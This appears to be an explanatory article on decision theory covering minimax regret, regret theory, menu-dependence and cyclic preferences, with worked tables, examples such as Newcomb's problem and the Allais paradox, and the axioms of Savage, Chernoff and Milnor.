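# Regret-Based and Benchmark Decision Rules and the Transitivity of Preference

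## Options, states, menus and cyclic preferences

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. Its orthodox rule, expected utility, scores each option using only that option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. Several rival rules score an option by comparing it with the others available. Minimax regret and regret theory compare what the agent gets with what it would have got by choosing differently. Benchmark theory measures every option against a benchmark value set separately for each state. Ratifiability tests whether an option still looks at least as good as its alternatives once the agent supposes that it will choose that option. Rules like these can produce preferences that are cyclic, or that reverse when an unwanted option is added to the menu. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this makes the rules irrational, and about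 when it leaves an agent worse off.

### Decision tables and expected utility

A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each state. An option, or act, is something the agent can choose, and a state is a way the world may be that the agent's choice does not cause. A menu is the set of options available in one decision. The table layout suits the theory Leonard Savage published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The options are to take the umbrella or leave it at home, and the states are rain and no rain. Leaving it at home means a very comfortable stroll if it doesn't rain and a miserable wet one if it does.

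In place of descriptions, the cells can hold utilities, numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. Here is a table with three acts and three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10/3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 11/3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An option's expected utility is the average of its row, with the probability of each state as the weight:

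EU(X) = Σ P(s) · u(X, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of s, and u(X, s) is the utility of choosing X in s. For A this comes to (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 10/3. Expected utility ranks C first, then B, then A, although each of the three is the best choice in exactly one state.

The averages would mean little if utilities showed only the order of outcomes. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the relative sizes of the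 gaps. Rules based on regret depend on these relative sizes because a regret is a gap between two utilities.

The calculation for A used only A's own row. Removing B from the menu leaves A's score at 10/3 and C's at 4.

### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent has a pairwise preference for A over B if it would choose A when only A and B were on the menu. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, finds this preference by keeping the states and payoffs, removing every other option, and updating the probabilities on the supposition that the agent takes one of the two that remain. Preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are cyclic if the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

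Cycles can arise from comparisons that each look sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally attractive. The buyer prefers box 2 to box 3 only for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for its blue ball. The example assumes some intransitivity from the start, because the buyer likes the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 2 but rates the red ball in box 3 level with both.

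No single list of scores can represent a cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. For a finite set of options, scores can represent a ranking exactly when it is transitive and complete, where "complete" means that the agent can compare any two options.

Voorhoeve, writing about the philosopher Larry Temkin, points to a practical drawback of cyclic preferences. Transitive judgements let an agent avoid choosing anything it regards as strictly worse than some alternative, but an agent facing a three-way cycle must choose an option it regards as worse than another on offer. The better-known argument is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off than refusing them all. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap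 she likes. If she starts with A, she can trade A for C, C for B and B for A, which leaves her with her original stamp and thirty cents less.

Temkin doubts that transitivity holds in general, because different factors may matter in different comparisons. For example, speed might decide the choice between cars A and B, safety the choice between B and C, and beauty the choice between A and C. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". Voorhoeve's point supports a weaker condition than full transitivity. Strict preferences only need to be free of cycles for every finite menu to contain at least one option that no other option beats.

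### When the menu changes

Gallow retells a story that philosophers credit to Sidney Morgenbesser. A waiter offers a man steak or chicken, and the man asks for steak. The waiter mentions that there is also fish. The man replies that in that case he will have the chicken.

The diner violates contraction consistency, the principle that an option an agent may choose from a larger menu is one it may also choose from any smaller menu that contains it. He may choose chicken from {steak, chicken, fish}, yet he does not choose it from {steak, chicken}. Writing Ch(S) for the options an agent may choose from menu S, the principle is:

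If x ∈ Ch(S) and x ∈ T ⊂ S, then x ∈ Ch(T).

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) notes that the Chernoff axiom is also called Sen's property α and, most often, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last name causes confusion because writers also use it for logically separate principles.

Some violations look reasonable. Erna, a dinner guest in the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would take it if there were an orange as well. Another guest would stay for tea rather than go home, but leaves when the host also offers cocaine. In a similar case from Gallow, someone dining with the boss picks soda over beer, but picks beer when whiskey is also on offer, to seem neither prim nor intemperate. Gallow does not count this as a real violation, because the whiskey changes what ordering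 a beer signals and so is not an irrelevant alternative. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without looking outside it, to the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The man in the restaurant seems foolish because it is hard to think of any aim for which the fish would matter.

Rules that score options by comparison violate the principle even when the extra option carries no news and no social meaning. A deliberately crude rule shows how. Score each option by the number of states in which nothing else on the menu pays more, then choose the highest score. Applied to the three-act table, it gives these results:

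| Menu | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 1, B 1, C 1 | any of them |
| A, B | A 1, B 2 | B |
| B, C | B 1, C 2 | C |
| A, C | A 2, C 1 | A |

The pairwise preferences form a cycle: B over A, C over B, and A over C. The cycle appears only when someone compares choices from different menus. Within a single menu, any rule that gives each option a number ranks the options from highest to lowest, possibly with ties, so no cycle can arise. Expected utility also avoids cycles across menus, because each option in this table keeps the same number wherever it appears.

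Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, distinguishes two kinds of transitivity. He writes x >_q y for "x is better than y, given that the set of alternatives is q". Ordinary transitivity holds the menu q fixed, so if x >_q y and y >_q z, then x >_q z. What he calls "super-transitivity" requires the same two premises to yield x >_r z for any other set r. Handfield argues that Temkin's supposed counterexamples break only super-transitivity. He also thinks that transitivity on a fixed menu is enough for most practical purposes, since it guarantees the agent an option that is not worse than any other. But without super-transitivity, an agent that has found apples better than bananas and bananas better than carrots cannot infer how apples compare with carrots on a different menu. Even a single preference may reverse, with x better than y on one menu and worse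 on another.

This loss matters more when the agent faces many decisions than when it faces one. No scoring rule can produce a cycle in a single choice from a fixed menu, but in a money pump the agent chooses from a succession of menus.

An agent with cyclic pairwise preferences violates contraction consistency, provided the agent may choose something from the full menu. As Gallow explains, whichever of A, B and C the agent may choose when all three are available, the agent prefers one of the others to it in a pairwise choice, and so may not choose it from that smaller menu. But an agent can violate contraction consistency without having cyclic preferences. Morgenbesser's diner reverses one preference, and nothing in the story implies that his pairwise preferences are cyclic.

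Minimax regret violates contraction consistency, a fact that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats as standard knowledge. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which Ida, a player who minimizes regret, has four actions, u, m, c and d. When all four are available, she is indifferent between u, m and c. Without u, she chooses only c. A single ranking cannot place m both level with c and below it, so the example needs a choice function, which lists the acceptable options for each menu. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) instead uses a separate ranking for each menu.

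Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reach a similar division from statistics in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They study utilities that depend on both what happened and what would have happened under the alternatives. These preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including transitivity, as long as they are defined over the full set of potential outcomes. Transitivity may fail when they are translated menu by menu into preferences over realized outcomes alone. Regret theory is a special case of that translation.

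### Choices that are evidence about the state

In the three-act table, choosing A tells the agent nothing about which state it is in. Robert Nozick made a different sort of decision famous in 1969 with Newcomb's problem, which he named after the physicist William Newcomb. Gallow's version has small numbers. A contestant on a game show may take one of two boxes, L (for "less") or M (for "more"). A predictor has already guessed which, and the guess settled what went into the boxes:

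| Option | Predictor guessed L | Predictor guessed M |
|---|---|---|
| L | $100 | $0 |
| M | $110 | $10 |

Whichever box the contestant takes, there is a 90% chance that the predictor guessed right. Nothing the contestant does now can change the contents.

Expected utility splits into two theories here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by its probability given that the agent chooses the option:

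V(X) = Σ P(s | X) · u(X, s)

With utility equal to dollars, V(L) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and V(M) = 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. An agent who follows EDT takes L. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of each state before the choice counts as evidence:

U(X) = Σ P(s) · u(X, s)

Let p be the probability that the predictor guessed L. Then U(L) = 100p, while U(M) = 110p + 10(1 − p) = 100p + 10. U(M) is $10 higher than U(L) for every p, so an agent who follows CDT takes M. When the choice gives no evidence about the state, as in the three-act table, P(s | X) equals P(s) and the two formulas agree.

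The case for M rests on the difference between causing a good result and receiving good news. V measures how glad the contestant would be to learn that she had taken a box. Taking L is excellent news because it suggests that the $100 is there, but it doesn't put the money there. In each state, M holds $10 more. Gallow illustrates this with a contestant who plays on behalf of a poor orphan, Oliver, who can see into the boxes. Oliver begs her to take M, as he would whatever he saw. A follower of EDT still takes L, and would pay $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from revealing the contents. She would pay because hearing them will lead her to take M, which she now values at 20, whereas L minus the payment is worth 30.

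The usual objection is that people who take L end up richer, averaging $90 against $20. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor gives more to people of that kind, and that being offered more money doesn't show that they chose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a partial reconciliation for Nozick's original version, in which the analogue of L is taking one box and leaving a visible $1,000 behind. Before the prediction, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational at the time of choice.

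The probability p depends on what the contestant expects herself to do. The more confident she is that she will take M, the more likely it is that the predictor guessed M, and the lower p is. This doesn't affect the ranking of the options in Newcomb's problem, where M ranks higher at every value of p. In other decisions the ranking changes as the agent makes up its mind, and each of two options can look worse than the other as soon as the agent settles on it.

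## Expected regret and minimax regret

An option's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best option on the menu in that state. In the three-act table, the best payoffs are 5 in state 1, 7 in state 2 and 4 in state 3. Subtracting each option's payoffs from these gives the regret table:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
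| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5/3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4/3 | 3 |

In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) preferred the word "loss" because "regret" sounded emotional and suggested that the person would eventually find out what she had missed. An agent that chooses A in state 3 has a regret of 4 even if it never learns which state it was in.

### Why expected regret changes nothing

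C has the lowest expected regret, followed by B and then A. Expected utility ranked the options in the same order, and it always will. Write m(s) for the best payoff on the menu in state s. Then the expected regret of an option X is:

ER(X) = Σ P(s) · [m(s) − u(X, s)] = Σ P(s) · m(s) − EU(X)

The first term on the right is the same for every option. In the three-act table it is (5 + 7 + 4)/3, or 16/3, so A's expected regret is 16/3 − 10/3 = 2. Since every option's expected utility is subtracted from the same total, the option with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected utility. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* uses the same step to show that a statistician with a single prior probability distribution reaches the same decision by minimizing expected regret as by maximizing expected payoff.

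A new option may raise m(s), but this adds the same amount to the expected regret of every existing option. If m(s) were the worst payoff in each state instead of the best, it would cancel in the same way, as would any other benchmark that takes one value per state.

The proof assumes that regret is a plain difference in utility and that the agent averages every option's regrets using the same probabilities. A benchmark can change which option a rule prefers only if the rule drops one of these assumptions. Minimax regret replaces the average with the worst case. Regret theory gives large regrets disproportionate weight, so one large regret can outweigh several small ones with the same total. Benchmark theory uses probabilities that vary with the option, so the benchmark no longer contributes the same amount to every option's score.

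### Minimax regret

Savage published the minimax regret rule in 1951. The agent finds the best payoff in each state, works out every option's regrets, notes the largest regret for each option, and chooses an option for which this number is smallest. In symbols, it minimizes

MR(X) = max over s of [m(s) − u(X, s)]

The rule uses no probabilities. On the full menu, B and C tie with a largest regret of 3, and A comes last with 4. To compare two options alone, the agent has to recalculate, because the best payoff in a state may have belonged to the missing option:

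| Menu | Best payoffs | Regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5, 7, 2 | A: 0, 2, 2; B: 3, 0, 0 | A (2 against 3) |
| B, C | 4, 7, 4 | B: 2, 0, 2; C: 0, 3, 0 | B (2 against 3) |
| A, C | 5, 5, 4 | A: 0, 0, 4; C: 1, 1, 0 | C (1 against 4) |

The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. Adding C to the menu also reverses the ranking of A and B. C yields 4 in state 3, where A yields 0 and B yields 2, so A's regret in that state rises from 2 to 4, while B's largest regret stays at 3, in state 1.

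Savage's version of the rule also lets the agent randomize. On the full menu, an agent that chooses A with probability 1/5 and B and C with probability 2/5 each has an expected regret of 1.6 in every state, and no other mixture has a lower maximum expected regret. Randomizing doesn't raise the best payoff in any state, so the regrets of the unmixed options and the cycle among them don't change.

### Why statisticians wanted the rule

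Savage developed minimax regret for statisticians who refused to attach probabilities to hypotheses and so couldn't calculate expected utility. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed that they choose the option with the best worst-case payoff, a rule now called maximin. Like expected utility, maximin scores each option using only the payoffs in its own row, so it avoids cycles. In the three-act table, maximin ranks C first, then B, then A.

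Savage thought maximin untenable because it can make evidence worthless. His example is a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1 either way. Using it is worth 1 if the ladder is sound and −10 if it isn't. Suppose the person can also run a free test that is right 95% of the time, whatever the ladder's condition, and do as the result suggests:

| Option | Payoff if defective | Payoff if sound | Largest regret |
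|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 | 9 |
| Follow the test | −1.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Maximin favours replacing the ladder without looking at the test, because the worst case is then −1, compared with −1.45 if the person follows the test. The same holds for any imperfect test. Minimax regret favours following the test, because regret leaves out the loss of 1 that she could not avoid with a defective ladder.

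An example in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) has the same structure. A firm sets a price from 0 to 4 without knowing what its only rival will charge. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the single customer will pay up to 4. Under maximin, the prices 1, 2, 3 and 4 are tied because the firm may earn nothing at any of them, even though it is certain to earn nothing at a price of 1. Minimax regret selects 3.

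Savage did not think minimax regret suited every decision. If someone offers an even-money bet that an event will happen, the largest regret is 1 for either taking or refusing the bet. Deciding by coin flip cuts the expected regret to 1/2 whether or not the event happens, so a coin flip is the minimax regret choice. Savage's example was a bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. He expected his readers to see that betting against obsolescence was a sound investment.

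The rule can also give up a lot for a small gain in the worst case. To estimate a proportion from a sample of 100,000, statisticians ordinarily use the sample proportion. The minimax estimate does only 0.64% better if the true proportion is exactly one half, and does worse if the true proportion is more than about 0.04 away from one half.

Savage found minimax regret most acceptable when the smallest achievable worst-case regret is low compared with what other serious options put at risk. He expected this to happen often in science, where a cheap observation can guide an important decision. Econometricians still use the rule to decide from trial data who should receive a treatment.

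### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret violates contraction consistency. Savage illustrated the objection with a customer who tells the butcher that, since there is goose, he will take duck instead of chicken. Let A and B in the three-act table be chicken and duck, and let goose yield 0, 0 and 4. Without goose, the largest regret is 2 for chicken and 3 for duck, so the customer takes chicken. Adding goose raises chicken's largest regret to 4, while duck's stays at 3 and goose's is 7, so he takes duck.

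Savage agreed that no rule with this feature can pick out the best available option, but replied that nobody claimed minimax regret could. People use it as a rule of thumb when they have no workable idea of which option is best, either because they reject probabilities for hypotheses or because their own probabilities are too vague to rely on.

He also thought the pattern was natural for a group. The three columns can be read as the values that three members of a banquet committee expect from each dish. The third member would get 2 from duck and nothing from chicken. Once goose is available, chicken leaves that member 4 short of the best dish instead of 2, and duck becomes the compromise. This reading makes sense of the reversal because each regret is a real person's complaint, whereas a single agent's regrets correspond to different possible states of the world.

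*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* sets out a result that makes the objection more serious for a single agent. If the agent may randomize, its minimax-regret choice also maximizes expected utility under a certain probability distribution, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. This distribution depends on the menu. With Savage's even-money bet, it gives the event a probability of 1/2. Adding a second bet that wins 3 if the event happens and loses 9 if it doesn't raises that probability to 0.8, and the agent should now take the original bet with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.1. Before, the agent refused to bet half the time, and now it never refuses. It acts as if obsolete engines had become more likely, although it has learned only that another bet is available.

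### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor asked which rules satisfy which general conditions. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied criteria for decisions in which the agent knows nothing about how likely the states are, and he published the work more widely in 1954. Three of his conditions describe changes to a decision table that should not alter the agent's ranking of the original options:

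- Row adjunction: someone adds an option.
- Column linearity: every option's payoff in one state rises by the same amount.
- Column duplication: someone splits a state into two states with identical payoffs.

The next table applies these changes to the three-act table. The "equal weights" rule, also called the principle of insufficient reason, treats all states as equally likely and maximizes the average payoff.

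| Change | Equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | B or C |
| Add an option paying 15, −20, −20 | C | C | A |
| Add 5 to every payoff in state 3 | C | A | B or C |
| Split state 2 into two states | B | C | B or C |

Each rule fails one of the conditions, and no rule can satisfy them all if it must also treat the states symmetrically and never choose an option that pays less than some alternative in every state. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's theorem that only equal weighting of the states meets these two requirements, satisfies column linearity, and ranks options independently of the menu. However, equal weighting fails column duplication.

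Chernoff's own postulates also lead to equal weights, according to another theorem that Maskin restates. Someone who has no probabilities and rejects minimax regret for Chernoff's reason therefore faces another problem, because their choice will depend either on how finely they happen to divide up the states (under equal weights) or on bonuses and penalties that they can't affect (under maximin). TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, treats row adjunction as particularly important for its field and column duplication as not important at all, and so favours equal weights. An agent with probabilities can avoid the conflict, because splitting a state also splits its probability and leaves every expected utility unchanged.

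Column linearity also shows how close minimax regret is to maximin. Adding 2 to every payoff in state 1 and 3 to every payoff in state 3 makes the best payoff 7 in all three states and leaves the regrets unchanged. The worst payoffs are now 3 for A, 4 for B and 4 for C, so maximin ranks the three as minimax regret does. Savage noted that the problems Wald regarded as typical already had a best payoff of zero in every state, so the two rules agreed on them.

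### Axioms that allow for the menu

Later writers looked for axioms that minimax regret does satisfy. Puppe and Schlag keep a weaker form of row adjunction, which requires a new option to leave the ranking of the others unchanged if, in every state, some existing option pays at least as much. Such an option can't raise the best payoff in any state, so the regrets of the existing options stay the same. For example, adding an option that pays 1 in every state doesn't change the regrets in the three-act table, whereas adding goose did because it paid more than both chicken and duck in state 3.

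Puppe and Schlag prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several others, provided that the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. The others include a complete and transitive ranking within each menu, symmetry, column duplication and a form of independence, which requires that the ranking stay the same if there is some chance that the agent will receive a fixed gamble instead of what it chose. Another condition, convexity, requires that an agent indifferent between two options like a coin toss between them at least as much as either one.

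*Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for an agent that anticipates regret but also has some view about which states are likely. In one special case, minimax regret with multiple priors, the agent considers a set of probability distributions, finds each option's highest expected regret across the set, and chooses the option for which this is lowest. This rule is equivalent to expected utility maximization if the set has one member, and to Savage's minimax regret if the set contains every distribution.

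The three-act table illustrates the cases in between, where the agent is sure only that each state has a probability of at least t. The worst distribution for an option gives t to each state and the remaining 1 − 3t to the state where its regret is largest. When only A and B are on the menu, the highest expected regret is 2 − 2t for A and 3 − 6t for B, so A is better if t is below 1/4 and B is better if t is above 1/4. When only B and C are on the menu, it is 2 − 2t for B and 3 − 6t for C, so B is better below 1/4 and C is better above it. C beats A at every possible value of t. The agent therefore has cyclic preferences when t is below 1/4 and ranks the options as expected utility does when t is above 1/4.

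*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brought several of these models into one framework and interpreted violations of menu independence as behavioural evidence of ambiguity, meaning that the agent doesn't settle on a single probability distribution. On this account, a reversal between menus reflects the agent's uncertainty rather than a mistake. This makes the behaviour intelligible, but it doesn't answer Chernoff, who doubted that an agent should respond to uncertainty this way.

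Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tried to repair the minimax regret rule. The iterated version satisfies eight conditions of rationality, and none of the common rules satisfies all eight. But it does so only for a restricted class of decision problems, and Nordbrock gave examples to show that the restrictions can't be removed.

### Does a fixed menu make the problem harmless?

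A defender of minimax regret can point out that cycles and reversals appear only across menus, so an agent who chooses once from a single menu never exhibits them. This is a good defence when the list of options is complete and the agent can't revisit its decision, but many decisions don't meet those conditions.

Whoever lists the options may be able to determine the result. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is the best in some scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. The new option should do far better in that scenario than the option it is meant to favour, and terribly in all the others. This creates large regrets in that scenario, which become the original options' maximum regrets, and the favoured option has the smallest. In the three-act table, adding an option with payoffs of 15, −20 and −20 makes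 A the choice, adding one with −20, 17 and −20 makes B the choice, and adding one with −20, −20 and 14 makes C the choice. Nobody would take the new option itself in any of these cases. A variant of the rule based on median regret resists this manipulation because extreme outcomes affect it less.

A defender might answer that the list should contain everything the agent could do. That would exclude invented options, but not real ones that the agent has no intention of taking. A planner comparing power stations or flood defences can also examine only a few designs, and whether a reckless one is among them could determine which of the sensible ones the rule selects.

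Menus also shrink as an agent acts. Suppose it starts with A, B and C, must reject one today, and will choose between the other two tomorrow. It plans to take B, which ties for best, and rejects C. Tomorrow the menu is {A, B}, and minimax regret selects A, the option it ranked last today. If the agent had planned to take C and rejected A, it would have ended up with B. In both cases it abandons its plan because its own rejection changed the menu, without learning anything about the state. It could keep to its plan by still measuring regret from the original best payoffs of 5, 7 and 4, but then options it can no longer choose would influence its choices. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, examines how far an agent that anticipates regret can let its choices depend on its opportunities and still be consistent over time.

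New evidence can lead an agent to abandon a plan even if the same actions remain available. In the statistical version of the rule, the agent chooses a complete policy before seeing any data, and the worst-case regret guarantee applies to the policy as a whole. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* gives the example of a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial results satisfy it. Minimax regret gives the regulator no standard way to reconsider once the data are in. It allows every prior distribution over the states, and if the data were possible in every state, updating all those priors gives back the same full set, so the regulator has learned nothing. The paper's solution is for the agent to predict how it will want to act after each possible result and choose its policy accordingly. This requires probabilities for the study's results,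 but not for the states.

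## Regret theory and why its preferences cycle

Unlike minimax regret, regret theory weights every state by its probability. It departs from expected utility by giving large differences between two options' outcomes more than proportional weight. David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published the theory in 1982 to describe how people choose between gambles, including choices that expected utility rules out.

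### The formula and the three-act table

The basic theory compares two options at a time. An agent prefers A to B when

Σ P(s) · Q(u(A, s) − u(B, s)) > 0

where Q is an increasing function with Q(−x) = −Q(x). Under this condition, a lead of x for A counts exactly as much in A's favour as a lead of x for B counts against it. It also makes Q(0) equal to 0, so states in which the two options pay the same drop out of the comparison.

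Loomes and Sugden built Q from the utility of outcomes and a function R for rejoicing or regret. In each state, x is the utility of A's outcome minus the utility of B's. An agent that chooses A gets the utility of A's outcome plus R(x). Had it chosen B, it would have got the utility of B's outcome plus R(−x). Q(x) is the difference between these totals, x + R(x) − R(−x).

Most versions of the theory also assume regret aversion. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, write ψ(x, y) for the weight of getting x when the other option would have paid y. An agent is regret averse if, whenever x > y > z,

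ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z)

One large difference then counts for more than the two smaller differences that add up to it. That is, Q(a + b) is greater than Q(a) + Q(b) for positive a and b. If Q(x) = x³, for example, a difference of 5 counts for 125, while differences of 2 and 3 together count for only 8 + 27 = 35.

Here is the three-act table with this Q. The states are equally likely, so the common factor of 1/3 can be left out.

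| Comparison | Differences in states 1, 2, 3 | Sum of differences | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3, −2, −2 | −1 | 27 − 8 − 8 = 11 |
| B over C | −2, 3, −2 | −1 | −8 + 27 − 8 = 11 |
| C over A | −1, −1, 4 | 2 | −1 − 1 + 64 = 62 |

All three sums of cubes are positive, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If Q is linear, the plain sums of differences decide, and the agent prefers C to B, B to A and C to A, as in expected utility theory. Linear preferences can never cycle because A's advantage over B, B's advantage over C and C's advantage over A add up to zero in every state. Their totals across states therefore also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Cubed differences need not add up to zero, so a cycle is possible.

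The cycle does not require Q to be a cube. If R(x) is x³/2, then Q(x) is x + x³, the three sums become 10, 10 and 64, and the cycle remains. But a less convex Q can remove it. Suppose that Q raises the size of a difference to the power n and keeps its sign. A beats B, and B beats C, when 3ⁿ is greater than 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ, which happens when n is above about 1.71. If n is between 1 and that threshold, the agent is still regret averse but ranks these options as expected utility does.

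As n grows, the largest difference eventually outweighs all the others combined. The agent then chooses the option with the largest single lead, as minimax regret does when there are two options. This is why minimax regret produced the same cycle in the same direction. For pairs of options, the agent follows expected utility at n = 1 and moves towards minimax regret as n increases.

### Gambles with the same odds

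Regret theory compares outcomes state by state, so its verdict depends on how the outcomes of two gambles line up. Suppose that a fair draw selects one of three equally likely states, and that the payoffs below are utilities:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 2 |

F, G and H each pay 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3. Any theory that depends only on the probability of each payoff must rank them equally. But F pays 2 more than G in state 1 and 1 less in each of the other two states, so if Q(x) = x³, F beats G by 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. G beats H and H beats F by the same amount. Every regret-averse agent has this cycle, because regret aversion implies that Q(2) is greater than 2Q(1).

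The agent still prefers F to G if we add 0.1 to each of G's payoffs. F then leads by 1.9 in state 1 and trails by 1.1 in states 2 and 3, and the cubes of these differences sum to about 4.2, which is still positive. Yet the new G gives at least as good a chance as F of reaching any given payoff, and a better chance of reaching some. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and most of them regard a preference for the dominated gamble as a mistake.

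Quiggin (1990), in *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory*, showed that regret-theoretic preferences must in general violate first-order stochastic dominance. They do satisfy the weaker principle that an agent prefers one option to another if it pays more in every state. Quiggin also found the exact dominance rule that fits the theory, which lies between these two conditions.

A defender can say that F and G are different prospects for someone who cares what the other gamble would have paid. But the defender must then give up the idea that only the outcomes and their odds matter to a choice.

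### Allais, common ratios and preference reversal

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices on which many people depart from expected utility. In Bikhchandani and Segal's version, the first choice is between a sure 1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. People commonly take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second.

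No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the sure million is better in the first choice only if 0.11 · u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 · u(5 million), and the second choice requires the opposite.

Regret theory can accommodate both. Let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 10 for 1 million and 14 for 5 million, and let Q(x) = x³. In the first choice, the sure million is better by 10 with probability 0.01, which contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The gamble is better by 4 with probability 0.10, which contributes 0.10 × 64 = 6.4. Since 10 exceeds 6.4, the agent takes the sure million. The 1% chance of getting nothing outweighs the 10% chance of a moderate improvement because the regret would be much greater.

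In the second choice, suppose that each ticket has its own separate draw:

| Result | Probability | Lead of the 5 million ticket | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tickets win | 0.011 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Only the 5 million ticket wins | 0.089 | 14 | 244.2 |
| Only the 1 million ticket wins | 0.099 | −10 | −99.0 |

The total is about 146 in favour of the 5 million ticket. Whichever ticket the agent picks will probably win nothing, and the agent may then find that the other ticket would have won. Missing 5 million is the larger regret, and the two regrets are almost equally likely.

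The Allais pattern here depends on the separate draws. Suppose a single draw from 100 numbers settles both tickets, with numbers 1 to 11 winning 1 million and numbers 2 to 11 winning 5 million. The 5 million ticket then leads by 4 with probability 0.10 and trails by 10 with probability 0.01. These are the same figures as in the first choice, so the agent takes the 1 million ticket and the Allais pattern disappears. Expected utility and other theories in which only the odds matter predict the same choice whether the draws are separate or shared, so experimenters can distinguish them from regret theory by changing how the tickets are drawn.

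The common-ratio pattern has a similar explanation. Many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a somewhat larger one, but switch when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Under expected utility, this division can't change the ranking. Let the prizes have utilities of 10 and 12, and again let Q be the cube. In the first choice, the sure prize gains 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 from the case where the gamble loses, and the larger prize gains 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from the case where it wins. After the division, with separate draws, the smaller prize wins alone with probability 0.20, which again contributes 200. The larger prize wins alone with probability 0.15, which contributes 0.15 × 1,728, or about 259, so the agent switches to it.

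Bikhchandani and Segal (2018), in *Regret in the Small and in the Large*, illustrate preference reversal with two bets. The safer bet wins 4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses 1. The long shot wins 16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses 1.5. People choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. If sellers value each bet exactly as much as its selling price, their preferences form a cycle. For any sum of money between the two prices, they prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to the money, and the money to the safer bet.

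Three simpler options, from an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which a significant number of people chose in a cycle, show how regret aversion can produce this:

| Option | State 1 (probability 0.3) | State 2 (probability 0.3) | State 3 (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer bet | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sure sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

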